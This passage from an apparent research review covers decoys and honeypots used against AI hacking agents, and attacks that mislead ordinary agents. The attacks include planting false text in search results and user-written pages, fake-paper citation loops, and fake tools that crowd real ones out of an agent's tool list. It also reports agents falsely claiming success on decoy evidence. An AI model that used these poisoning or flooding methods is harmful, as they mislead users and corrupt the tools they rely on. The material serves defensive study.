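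Each scanner was limited to either 20 minutes or 100 rounds, so every visit to a decoy left less time for the real site. A scanner with a larger budget might have reached more of it. The 93% doesn't reflect only the choices of language models, because two of the scanners try some web addresses from a ready-made list. Some decoy routes can also answer addresses that WebMaze never prepared, so there were more decoy addresses than decoy pages.

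Zeng and colleagues ran the same scanners against CHeaT, the tool that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built to plant their false messages. On DVWA, the scanners still reached between 92% and 100% of the vulnerable pages. On the OWASP Benchmark, one scanner's coverage fell from 100% to 11%, but coverage barely changed for the other two. Unlike a connected set of false pages, false statements on a page didn't reliably keep the scanners busy.

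### Decoys that grow as the agent explores

WebMaze prepares most of its decoys before the attack. AgentSnare creates them during the attack, in response to what the agent does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, argue that strong agents soon recognise fixed decoys and return to the real target, so a defender has to keep supplying new ones that fit the agent's current line of attack. The system works in four steps:

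1. A program in front of the real website advertises a maintenance login in places that attackers often check, such as page comments and the site's instructions to search engines. The login leads to a fake computer.
2. When the agent looks at something that doesn't yet exist there, such as a settings file, a small language model invents its contents. The model takes into account the agent's earlier commands and everything the fake computer has already revealed.
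3. Ordinary code checks the invention against a record of established facts and rejects anything that contradicts them.
4. If the agent returns to the same file, ordinary code answers from that record, so the file reads the same each time.

To train the small model, Wang and colleagues had a larger one play the attacker. For each command, they generated several fake outputs and kept the one most likely to make the simulated attacker continue exploring the decoy. This produced 24,807 training examples.

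They then tested AgentSnare on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. The attackers were PentestGPT agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, with a limit of 200 tool calls. Each model had three attempts at each application, for a total of 60 model-application pairs, and they counted an application as exploited if any of the three attempts worked. The comparison included 13 fixed plants of the kind that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used, and two interactive honeypots, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd.

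| Defence | Share of tool calls spent on the decoy | Share of the agents' success claims that rested on decoy evidence | Pairs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed plants | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The 13 fixed plants did not change the number of successful attacks, although the earlier calculation would have predicted that five were almost certain to work. Wang and colleagues examined why each plant failed. Agents ignored six because those plants were unrelated to the attack in progress, and dropped five after one or two checks. They passed over the other two because they had stronger evidence from the real site, where they already had a working exploit.

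This is evidence against relying on a handful of generic fakes, but it is weaker evidence about using thousands. An agent can easily run one or two checks on each of five fakes. The same checks on 3,000 fakes would take 3,000 to 6,000 tool calls, at least 15 times the budget in this test.

AgentSnare's result is striking because the real website stayed open throughout and about half of the agents' calls did not go to the decoy. False claims of success may explain part of the result, since an agent that treats the attack as complete has less reason to keep looking for the real vulnerability. Agents submitted evidence of a completed attack 724 times, and 648 of those submissions relied on something found in the decoy.

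The researchers also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them, using another MiniMax model as the attacker. The attacker exploited 6 of the 15 applications with no defence, 3 with an untrained version of the small model, and none with the full system. When the researchers replaced the small model with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Luna, the attacker exploited 1 application with the record of established facts and 4 without it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that keeping a story consistent matters at least as much as writing it well.

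A decoy that adapts to the agent can reduce successful attacks without stopping most of them. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight hacking agents, each with two models and three runs per model, on a web application with one vulnerable endpoint (an address that accepts requests) and one honeypot endpoint that adjusted its answers to the attacker. The agents reached the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence (95.8%), 44 with a fixed decoy, 43 with a decoy that escalated after a set number of interactions, and 38 with AgentTrap (79.2%).

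Six of the eight lost successes came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, both running on DeepSeek models. They were also the only agents that revealed the attacker's API key, the password for its model service, when AgentTrap presented the key as something the exploit needed. Most of the other agents were delayed only briefly by a single decoy next to a single real target, because they could investigate both within one run.

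### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used decoys to identify the attacker and then cut it off from the real target. Before the attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's code and listed up to ten places where an intruder was likely to attack. It then planned decoy pages, fake endpoints and false credentials. During the attack, a router program monitored each visitor. Once a visitor used a decoy or attacked one of the predicted places, the router directed all of that visitor's further requests to an isolated copy of the application.

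A second version of the defence added extra rules for identifying attackers and a language model that placed new fakes during the attack. The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a hacking framework that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this test. Criminals and spies had already used ARTEX in real intrusions.

| Attacker and tasks | No decoys | Planned decoys and router | With live decoys and extra rules |
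|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 compromised | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The live decoys brought no statistically significant improvement over the planned ones, partly because the planned ones had left little to improve. Each attacker tried each task only once per condition, and nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the planned decoys were invalid.

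The decoys did little to confuse ARTEX. With the planned decoys, its exploits still worked on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, but only on the copy. The protection came from the router, which typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests. The signal was an attack on one of the predicted places in 28 of the 51 valid runs and a decoy in the other 23. Roh and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that blocks an identified attacker, so the benefit of sending it to a copy instead is unclear.

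ARTEX presented a planted secret to its operator as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of these it had no working exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

### Does the number of fakes matter, or their variety?

None of these studies separates the effect of volume from the effect of diversity. That would require changing the number of fakes while keeping their variety the same, or the reverse.

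| Study | Fakes | Attacking models | Control | What changed between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, task list | About 60 at 10,000 tokens | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | The list before any additions | Number and length together |
| The same, practice machines | 10 per machine | GPT-4o | No decoys | Decoys or none |
| Tracebit | Nine techniques | Seven recent models | Canaries only | Technique |
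| Singer and colleagues | 10 honeypots in the basic version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No decoys | Type of decoy and response |
| Zeng and colleagues | 8–405 pages, 43–7,183 traps | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | Original site | Type of trap |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentSnare | 13 fixed, or created on demand | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.3 | No decoys | Fixed or adaptive |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentTrap | One endpoint | Claude and DeepSeek models | No decoys | Fixed or adaptive |
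| Roh and colleagues | Decoys planned for each application | Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No decoys | Planned or live decoys, and router rules |

Zeng and colleagues removed one type of trap at a time. When they removed the traps that WebMaze adds as separate elements, the decoy share for one scanner fell from 89% to 9%. But WebMaze can place these traps widely across a site, so removing them may also have removed many of the entrances to the decoy world. The size of the decoy world varied about 50-fold between the 12 applications, yet the average decoy share stayed above 76% for every scanner on every application. This hints that a few dozen pages may work about as well as a few hundred, although the applications differed in many other ways.

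Singer and colleagues gave a scripted attacker a false map of an industrial network and concentrated the decoys around the network's critical machines. This slowed the attacker 3.2-fold compared with the ordinary layered defence. Placement can therefore matter a great deal, even without more decoys.

These experiments therefore don't show whether 3,000 fakes would delay an agent longer than 30, or whether 3,000 different fakes would work better than 3,000 copies. The case for varied fakes rests on what deduplication can and can't remove, and on tests of models reading long texts. The results with hacking agents are consistent with that case, but equally consistent with the view that relevance, consistency and a quick response account for most of the decoys' effect.

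The useful number of decoys also depends on their purpose. Suppose a network has one real target and F fakes, and an agent tests them in random order. If touching any fake triggers an alarm and a response, the agent succeeds only if it tests the real target first, which has a probability of 1/(F + 1). Without an alarm, the decoys delay the agent, which needs an average of F/2 + 1 tests to find the target.

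| Fakes | Chance of reaching the real target before any fake | Average tests needed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 6 |
| 100 | 1% | 51 |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 1,501 |

With an alarm, the first ten decoys provide most of the protection. Without one, ten decoys add a few calls to the agent's run, and a defender would need hundreds or thousands to use up a budget of 200 calls.

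## Does it help an agent to know that some results are fake?

An attacker who expects decoys can warn the agent in its prompt and add published research on recognising honeypots. This helps only if the agent can suspect that some items may be fake, identify which ones are, and leave those alone while pursuing the rest. Experiments from 2026 show that agents can suspect a fake and attack it anyway, or avoid one without noticing it.

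An agent can't use a general warning to identify which results are fake. Suppose it learns that 3,000 of the 3,003 entries in its scan are fake. As far as it knows, every entry is equally likely to be fake, so it has no reason to test one before another. It will still reach its first real service at about the 751st entry on average. The agent may respond to the warning by making one quick check per entry instead of ten, or by giving up. To rank the entries, it needs evidence that is more common among fakes than among real services.

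### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) summarise *Honeyquest for LLMs*, their study at the security company Horizon3.ai. They gave 21 models a questionnaire that other researchers had used on 47 human red-teamers, who attack systems to test their security. Each of its 174 questions shows a snapshot of a system, such as a list of files or a web server's log. The model marks the lines it would attack and the lines it thinks are traps.

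The models attacked 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for the humans. They also marked more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% compared with 44%. Even when a model had identified a trap in its written reasoning, it attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and attacked 68%. Across the 21 models, how often a model named traps barely correlated with how often it attacked them.

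Prinos and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't make a model more resistant. Newer versions of Claude Opus and GPT did somewhat better, however. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. All of these are still about twice the human rate.

The published examples suggest that "naming a trap" covers different things. Opus 4.7 noticed an absurdly old software version, considered that it might be a honeypot, and decided it was worth probing anyway. Kimi K2.5 identified two lines as decoys but failed to identify the planted trap, a third line, which it then attacked. If the study counted many answers like Kimi's as recognition, the 73.4% figure overstates how often models ignored their own judgement.

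A questionnaire also leaves out the consequences of being wrong. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn from a fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. Marking a suspicious line used none of the model's budget and set off no alarm. Under those conditions, it can be sensible to attack something that is probably a trap, because there is a small chance of a gain and nothing to lose.

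The missing budget may also explain why decoys didn't distract the models from real weaknesses. A decoy reduced the humans' attacks on real weaknesses by 22% but had no significant effect on the models' attacks. Prinos and colleagues infer that defenders can't rely on decoys to draw an AI attacker away from real assets. But a model can mark both the decoy and the real weakness in a questionnaire, whereas an agent in a live attack has to spend tool calls on each. In the WebMaze experiments, where scanners had limited time or rounds, decoys kept them from nearly all the vulnerable pages on two of the three sites.

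### What a warning does in a live attack

Live tests have given different results. In an earlier study, Tracebit ran ten models against a cloud account containing canaries, in 951 runs according to *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026). Cox reports that warning an agent it might face deception made it significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. In Horizon3.ai's study, hrbrmstr notes, success dropped sharply for Claude Opus 4.7, and the Horizon3.ai team itself points out the conflict with Tracebit's results. The two studies used different prompts, decoys and kinds of task, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

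A warning that some results are fake can change behaviour without improving the ability to identify them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional red-teamers attacked a test network. Those told about possible deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. An agent that becomes cautious about everything will avoid some decoys, but it will also pass over real targets.

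Defenders can exploit that caution. Cox observes that a defender doesn't write the attacker's prompt and so can't add the warning there. But a defender can plant a warning on the network for the agent to read. In Tracebit's October 2026 tests, four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the fake report labelling real targets as canaries, and in 2 of 40 runs with it.

Warnings don't always make an agent less effective. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to attack real, vulnerable versions of 16 web applications, with and without a notice that the application might be a honeypot. Average success was 75% without the notice and 79% with it. Each agent faced one application at a time and had a specific exploit to achieve. Tracebit's agents explored an account full of possible targets, so they had more chances to avoid a real one.

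### Known honeypots have known fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a feature that reveals the software behind a honeypot, such as a login that accepts any password or a reply that stays the same whatever the visitor sends. It is evidence about a particular service, unlike a general warning. Copies of the same honeypot program usually share a fingerprint until somebody changes the code or settings.

Cordeiro and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. Their hacking agent, Rouxii, uses ordinary code to probe services and a language model to choose the probes and decide which services are honeypots. They used three open-weight models, each with about 30 billion parameters. The targets were three well-known open-source honeypots:

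- Cowrie imitates a computer that accepts remote logins over SSH.
- Conpot imitates an industrial controller, with a web page and two industrial protocols, Modbus and S7.
- GasPot imitates the gauge that reports fuel levels in a petrol station's tanks.

The researchers arranged these in 11 combinations, some of which replaced Cowrie with a real SSH server or left SSH out. They ran every model on every combination 12 times in each of two versions. One showed the model each probe's raw output. The other used the same probes but labelled any known fingerprints in the output and gave the model a rule for classifying honeypots.

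| Imitated service | Identified without fingerprint labels | Identified with them |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, SSH | 68% | 98% |
| Conpot, web page | 38% | over 99% |
| GasPot, tank gauge | 2% | 99% |
| Conpot, S7 | 2% | over 99% |
| Conpot, Modbus | 0% | 90% |
| All 1,008 cases | 19% | 97% |

Cordeiro and colleagues collected 1,544 reports in total, 792 of them from these two versions. The rest came from two other hacking agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, which had no fingerprint knowledge. PentestGPT identified 11% of the honeypots it faced, and HackingBuddy identified 16%.

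The models wrongly flagged the real SSH server as fake in 7 of 142 verdicts (4.9%) without the labels, but only once (0.7%) with them, so the labels hadn't just made the models more likely to call things fake. These rates come from repeated tests of one real service. The researchers had no real industrial equipment, so they couldn't measure how often the agent would mistake a genuine controller for a honeypot.

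The paper concludes that "framing, not evidence" limited detection. The telltale features were present in almost every industrial case in both versions, 853 of 857 without the labels and 861 of 861 with them. Without the labels, the model received this evidence but usually didn't interpret it as a sign of deception.

The word "framing" understates how much the second version helped. Ordinary code had already found the fingerprints, and the prompt explained what they meant, so the model mostly had to apply a rule. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe the problem as a gap in the models' knowledge, and the table supports this. Without labels, Gemma 4 identified Cowrie in all 48 cases but none of the 288 cases involving the other services. SSH is a common protocol that appears often in the models' training data, while little is written about fuel tank gauges.

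An agent can correctly identify a fake partly for a bad reason. In one run, PentestGPT identified Conpot's web page as a honeypot because the page gave a last-modified date in 1993 and a current date in July 2026, which the model took to be in the future. The 1993 date was a useful clue, but the 2026 date was probably the date of the experiment.

These results apply directly to a defender who installs a popular honeypot and leaves it unchanged. Many defenders seem to do this. An internet-wide study that Cordeiro and colleagues cite needed only a single packet per honeypot to identify 7,605 of them, and more than a quarter had gone at least 31 months without an update. The results are much weaker evidence about a decoy written for one network, because nobody has published its fingerprint.

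### From identifying a honeypot to avoiding it

Cordeiro and colleagues also asked the models what they would do next, once without a warning and once after telling them that honeypots were present. Without fingerprint labels, the warning led the models to avoid 23% of the targets they had first chosen to attack, compared with 40% when they had the labels. These targets included the real server as well as honeypots, so some of the added caution may have been misplaced.

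When the labels were absent, the models still recommended attacking 27% of the services they had identified as honeypots, and 21% when the labels were present. Similar behaviour was much more common in the Honeyquest study. Some of the models' recommendations were deliberate, because the experiment offered attacking a known honeypot as a legitimate option.

A developer can avoid leaving this decision to the model by writing a rule that turns suspicion into a choice of target. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, tested one with two rounds of checking:

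1. Before trying to break in, a program sends unusual opening messages to the host and compares the replies with those of known honeypots and real servers. It rejects the host only if two separate probes both point to a honeypot.
2. The agent ranks the remaining hosts and attacks the one with the highest score.
3. Once inside, a program runs harmless commands and checks that the replies are consistent. It then tries to send data from the host to a machine the attacker controls. If either check fails, the agent leaves.

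The score in the second step is

s = bV − (1 − b)P − μc

Here b is a rating from 0 to 1 of how genuine the host looks, V is the severity of its known vulnerability on the same scale, and P is the penalty for entering a honeypot. The last term, μc, lowers the score of a host on which the agent has already used a lot of its budget, especially if the agent is using its budget too fast.

Xie and colleagues set P at 0.438, based on the average loss from entering a honeypot under a simpler stopping rule. If the agent has spent nothing on a host and V is 0.8, the host is worth entering only when b is above about 0.35. If P were zero, any host with even a slight chance of being real would have a positive score. A model filling in a questionnaire is in roughly this position, because attacking a trap there has no penalty.

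The researchers tested the policy on 8 honeypots and 12 real vulnerable machines, with an agent based on OpenAI's older o3-mini. The first check rejected four honeypots and no real machines. A check based only on banners rejected three honeypots and one real machine. Among the remaining hosts, ranking by severity alone did worse than random order, which suggests that the remaining honeypots advertised serious vulnerabilities. Ranking by how genuine the hosts looked put real machines in the top three places.

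The check after entry was correct in all 16 cases and cut the average cost of entering a honeypot from $0.50 to about $0.04. But the researchers had configured the network so that only real machines could send data out. Defenders often contain honeypots this way to stop intruders from using them against others. Many companies also restrict outgoing traffic from their real servers, which this check would reject as fake.

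With a budget of $5, the full policy broke into 11 real machines over three runs, compared with 9 for an agent that divided its budget equally and 7 for one that chose at random. With $1, all three did equally well. The benefit is therefore modest when most hosts are real. It could be much larger in a network flooded with fakes, but only if the checks could detect them, and the first check missed half of the honeypots here.

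### Decoys without a fixed fingerprint

A language model can write a honeypot's replies on demand, so there is no fixed script for an attacker to learn to recognise. Vero and colleagues built such honeypots for the same 16 web applications by giving five inexpensive models the description of each application and having them answer the attacker's requests. The attacking agents knew they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave.

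On average, the agents identified these model-driven honeypots only 24% of the time, although they caught most of the simple rule-based ones that the researchers built for comparison. They also sent the model-driven honeypots more requests, an average of 78.5 per visit compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones. Google's Gemini CLI, the only agent tested against an off-the-shelf honeypot called Trapster, identified it at least 97% of the time. Trapster did not simulate the applications closely, even when a language model wrote its replies.

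Gemini CLI detected more of the model-driven honeypots than the other agents did, but its verdicts were unreliable because it flagged real applications at a similarly high rate. An agent that labels everything fake would detect every honeypot but would never attack a real application.

Agents that detected a model-driven honeypot usually cited replies that contradicted earlier ones or the application's description. In one test, the researchers left earlier requests out of the honeypot's context whenever a small model classified them as unnecessary, and Gemini CLI's detection rate rose from 38% to 66%. Agents also cited slow replies, since even the fastest models in the main test had a median response time of more than three seconds. But a honeypot using a faster model, which replied in 0.6 seconds, was still detected 50% of the time.

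Honeypots also became easier to spot when Vero and colleagues instructed them to do more than imitate the application. Detection averaged 45% for honeypots instructed to convince attackers that the application was secure, and 50% for those instructed to attempt prompt injection.

AgentSnare avoids many of these contradictions by generating its decoys as the agent explores and keeping a record of what it has revealed. Wang and colleagues tested it against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4 to see whether an agent that checks for deception could escape.

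| AgentSnare against GPT-5.4 | PentestGPT, not warned | Rouxii, looking for decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls spent on the decoy | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Calls spent on the decoy after first entering it | 45.0% | 50.2% |
| Success claims that rested on decoy evidence | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| Applications exploited, out of 15 | 0 | 0 |

Looking for decoys didn't reduce the time the agent spent on them. It made the agent more careful about what it accepted as proof of success, but more than three-quarters of its claims were still based on fake evidence. The two columns differ in the hacking agent used as well as its level of awareness, so the warning may not explain every change. The lack of successful exploits is also weak evidence that the defence works, because Rouxii exploited only 3 of the 15 applications without any defence.

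Rouxii's poor result here is consistent with its 97% success against Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot. Its advantage came from known flaws in those programs, and AgentSnare had no published flaws to look up.

### Fakes that the agent has to use

An agent cannot recognize some fakes until it uses them. A planted password or access key looks like a real one, and trying it may set off an alarm. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes several small experiments with such a key on a mock web service that held protected records.

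In the first experiment, a debug page leaked a real key. The decoys, including a backup file with a fake key in it, were elsewhere on the site. A small local model found the real key and exported the records in six requests. It never requested a decoy because it found what it needed first, so its success isn't evidence of good judgement. There was only one run of each version, so the result is just an example of how a decoy can fail.

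Ghifiardi then put the bait where the agent would look for the real key, and tested a second small model in 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

| What the debug page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which it used the planted key |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | – |
| An error, because the leak was closed | 0 of 20 | – |
| A planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

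Closing the leak was enough to protect the records. The planted key added detection, because the system blocked the agent as soon as it tried the key. Ghifiardi didn't test a warned attacker, but a warned agent couldn't have told from the key's text whether it was real. It would have had to either try the key and risk detection or give up that route.

An agent doing legitimate work can be fooled by the same decoy. In another test, Ghifiardi gave an agent the correct key in its prompt, but it fetched the debug page, used the planted key instead and lost its access. A company that treats every use of a decoy as an attack could therefore block its own agents.

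### Which fakes yield to knowledge

Knowing about fakes helps an agent most when they share a flaw, because the agent can then use one fact to detect them all, even if their text differs. A program like Portspoof can give every port a different banner, so comparing the text won't reveal the fakes, but an agent that knows how the program behaves can check every port for that behaviour.

Suppose all 3,000 fakes in the running example came from honeypots with known fingerprints, and an agent matched Rouxii's rates of 97% and 0.7%. After probing every service, it would have about 86 fakes left and, almost always, all three real services. It would then reach a real one at about the 23rd attempt on average, rather than the 751st. If only half of the fakes had a known fingerprint, more than 1,500 would remain, and the agent would reach a real service at about the 387th attempt on average.

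An agent that knows decoys exist can detect one that contradicts itself, but it has to interact with the decoy long enough to notice, and a decoy with a consistent record has fewer contradictions to find. Knowing about decoys helps least when an entry only has to look plausible in a list. A scan entry for an invented database has no earlier replies to contradict and may reveal nothing about the software that produced it. The agent has to connect before it can check for that software's known fingerprints, and if the entry is bait with an alarm attached, connecting may be enough to expose the agent.

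## What happens to ordinary agents whose searches or tool lists are flooded?

An attacker who targets an agent doing legitimate work usually controls only a small part of what the agent might read, such as a web page, a catalogue entry or a line in the contaminated logs described earlier. But a search program, or *retriever*, picks the items that best match the request, often just five or ten from the whole web or a catalogue of 10,000 tools, and only those enter the context window. A few fakes can therefore do a lot of harm if the retriever keeps choosing them.

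### From poisoned collections to the live web

Early research on this problem, such as *PoisonedRAG*, concerned systems that search a fixed collection of documents once per question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that outsiders often can't write to a private collection. A research agent on the open web runs many searches per question, and an attacker can't predict their wording.

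The researchers found that attackers can get around both obstacles, because agents researching a topic keep returning to the same few Reddit threads, videos and wiki pages, where anyone can add text. They tested three open-source research agents, all running on the older model GPT-4o-mini, on 176 questions about 11 topics. For each agent and topic, they intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet of the user-written page that turned up most often. They did not change any real pages.

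Agents mentioned the invention in 38% to 51% of their reports when they received the altered snippet. The rate across all questions was lower, at 22% to 37%, because the search didn't always return the page. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The false text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that could have used it mentioned the invention.

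Filtering out odd-looking text would have made things worse, because the false snippets were slightly more fluent than ordinary posts and the filter would have removed more of the genuine posts.

User-written sites supplied 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers didn't attack either product, since that would have meant publishing false text on the live web.

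### When one false document is enough

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tests what happens once an agent finds a planted document. Agents running on the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b answered 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that take several searches. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer that another model had given and had a language model write a document supporting it.

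When Salesforce put the document containing the planted answer directly into the search results, the agents returned that answer about 80% of the time. Whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference. After seeing it, the agents searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. Salesforce concludes that the agents switched from looking for an answer to trying to confirm one, and that they often gave the planted answer even when they found nothing to support it.

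The researchers then had the agents search a collection in which the planted documents were mixed with more than 100,000 genuine ones. With one false document per question, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the documents were as persuasive as before, the agent would have found them for only about 29% of the questions. The attack would then have failed mostly because the agent didn't find the false document, and rarely because it found the document but doubted it.

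These questions were too hard for the agents even without an attack. The larger model answered only about a fifth correctly, so the false document usually had no right answer to displace. However, *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that a single plausible false article at the top of the search results also badly reduced the accuracy of leading models when correct evidence was available. The experiment tested only the top position, so a false article further down might do less harm.

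### What more false documents add

Salesforce also tried three vaguer documents per question, each supporting one of the facts mentioned in the question. The larger model gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time, less often than with one specific document. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding documents, because the three documents also matched the questions less closely.

Other researchers varied the number of false search results more directly. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports results for six combinations of research software and language model. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), Zhan, Zhou and colleagues asked five agents to check 150 factual claims, with false passages making up one, three or five of every ten search results. They measured the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.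 *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar test with ten search results, in which a model had to accept or reject a fabricated claim.

| Study and outcome | No false documents | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Deep Research Reliable?*: false conclusions | 0% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues: wrong verdicts | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
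| *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*: claims accepted | – | 88.1% | – | at least 98.0% |

In the first two rows, one false document did more damage than the next four combined. In the third, the model accepted most claims after a single document, but adding more still cut the share it rejected from 11.9% to 2% or less.

The models behind these averages differed widely. In the fact-checking test, going from one false result to five raised DeepSeek-V3's rate of wrong verdicts from 35% to 66%, while Qwen2.5's rate was already 71% with one. False passages written like neutral news reports misled the agents more often (54.8% of the time) than formal, citation-heavy text (42.4%) or rumours (36.9%).

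*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy fell as the share of false passages rose, and that models often abandoned answers they had previously got right. The experiment used only two models and a small set of questions.

None of these tests shows what hundreds of false documents in the context window would do. On the web, extra copies also give the search more chances to return at least one. When Zhang and colleagues altered three pages per topic instead of one, the share of reports that mentioned the fabricated information rose by 9 to 11 percentage points for each agent. For two of the three agents, most of the increase came from receiving false text more often. The third received it only slightly more often but became more likely to repeat it.

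### False trails

Fake content can also waste an agent's time even if the agent believes none of it. Zhan and colleagues call this a *depth* attack, and they call filling search results with falsehoods a *breadth* attack. Their term for both is *Adversarial Environmental Injection*.

In the depth experiments, agents reviewed the research literature on a topic, using tools that searched for papers, opened them and listed their references. The tools drew on a saved copy of 9,878 real papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in circles of two, three or five. Each agent could make ten tool calls.

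The table shows how often each model opened at least one fake paper, and how often it gave a wrong verdict in the fact-checking test when half the search results were false. The last five are newer models that the researchers added later, with up to 100 runs of each attack.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered the false trail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
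| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trail in 7 of those 8, so its low entry rate doesn't show that it was cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used the tools sparingly, but it entered the trail in 50.9% of the runs where it followed references. Claude Sonnet 4.6's higher rate may therefore reflect more thorough research rather than poorer judgement.

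Among the older models other than Llama, agents that entered the trail spent 43% to 73% of their paper lookups on fakes. Agents went round a circle repeatedly in only 0.9% of 2,308 runs, although the paper describes the danger as "infinite loops". More often they used up their budget after going round once, or trusted a fake paper and carried on. The length of the circle made almost no difference, which is unsurprising with only ten calls. The quality of the fakes mattered more, as agents entered 55.4% of trails made of convincing papers but 26.4% of those with obvious errors, such as an invented journal.

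Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to one attack doesn't predict resistance to the other. They trained a statistical model to predict which runs of one attack would succeed, based on features such as writing style and the number of tool calls, then tested it on the other attack. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That test shows that the two attacks succeed for different reasons, but a model's scores against them may still be related. Leaving out Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against both attacks among the older models, and Qwen2.5 did worst against both. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest rates on both. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that resisting one attack often makes a model more vulnerable to the other. But a model that does well against one attack can still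 often fall for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest wrong verdicts of all ten models and still entered most of the false trails.

Telling agents to scrutinise tool output stopped the depth attack completely in a small follow-up test, but the agents also became suspicious of genuine results. When there was no attack, the share of tasks they completed fell from 83% to 54%.

### Fake tools that hide the real ones

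Flooding has its clearest effect when an attacker wants to keep the real item out of the context window. Some agents can use thousands of tools, too many to describe in every prompt. Their software therefore uses embeddings to compare the request with each tool's name and description, and shows the agent only the *k* closest tools.

Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, show how an attacker can take over this list with fake tools whose descriptions resemble the requests people make. The fakes fill the whole list for a request q when

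a_k(q) < b₁(q)

where a_k(q) is the distance from the request to the k-th closest fake, and b₁(q) is the distance to the closest real tool. Suppose a user asks whether the air in Leeds is safe for running today, and k is 5. The retriever might rank an invented catalogue like this:

| Rank | Tool | Similarity to the request | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running air check (fake) | 0.76 | Yes |
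| 2 | Outdoor air today (fake) | 0.75 | Yes |
| 3 | City air safety (fake) | 0.74 | Yes |
| 4 | Exercise air guide (fake) | 0.73 | Yes |
| 5 | Daily air advice (fake) | 0.72 | Yes |
| 6 | Air quality index (real) | 0.55 | No |
| 7 | Pollution data (real) | 0.52 | No |

These five results are all fake, so a perfect filter would reject them and leave the agent with no tools. A filter that keeps 95% of real items would also return no real tools, because there are none among the five. To recover the real tools, the software has to either remove the fakes from the catalogue before searching or search again and look further down the ranking.

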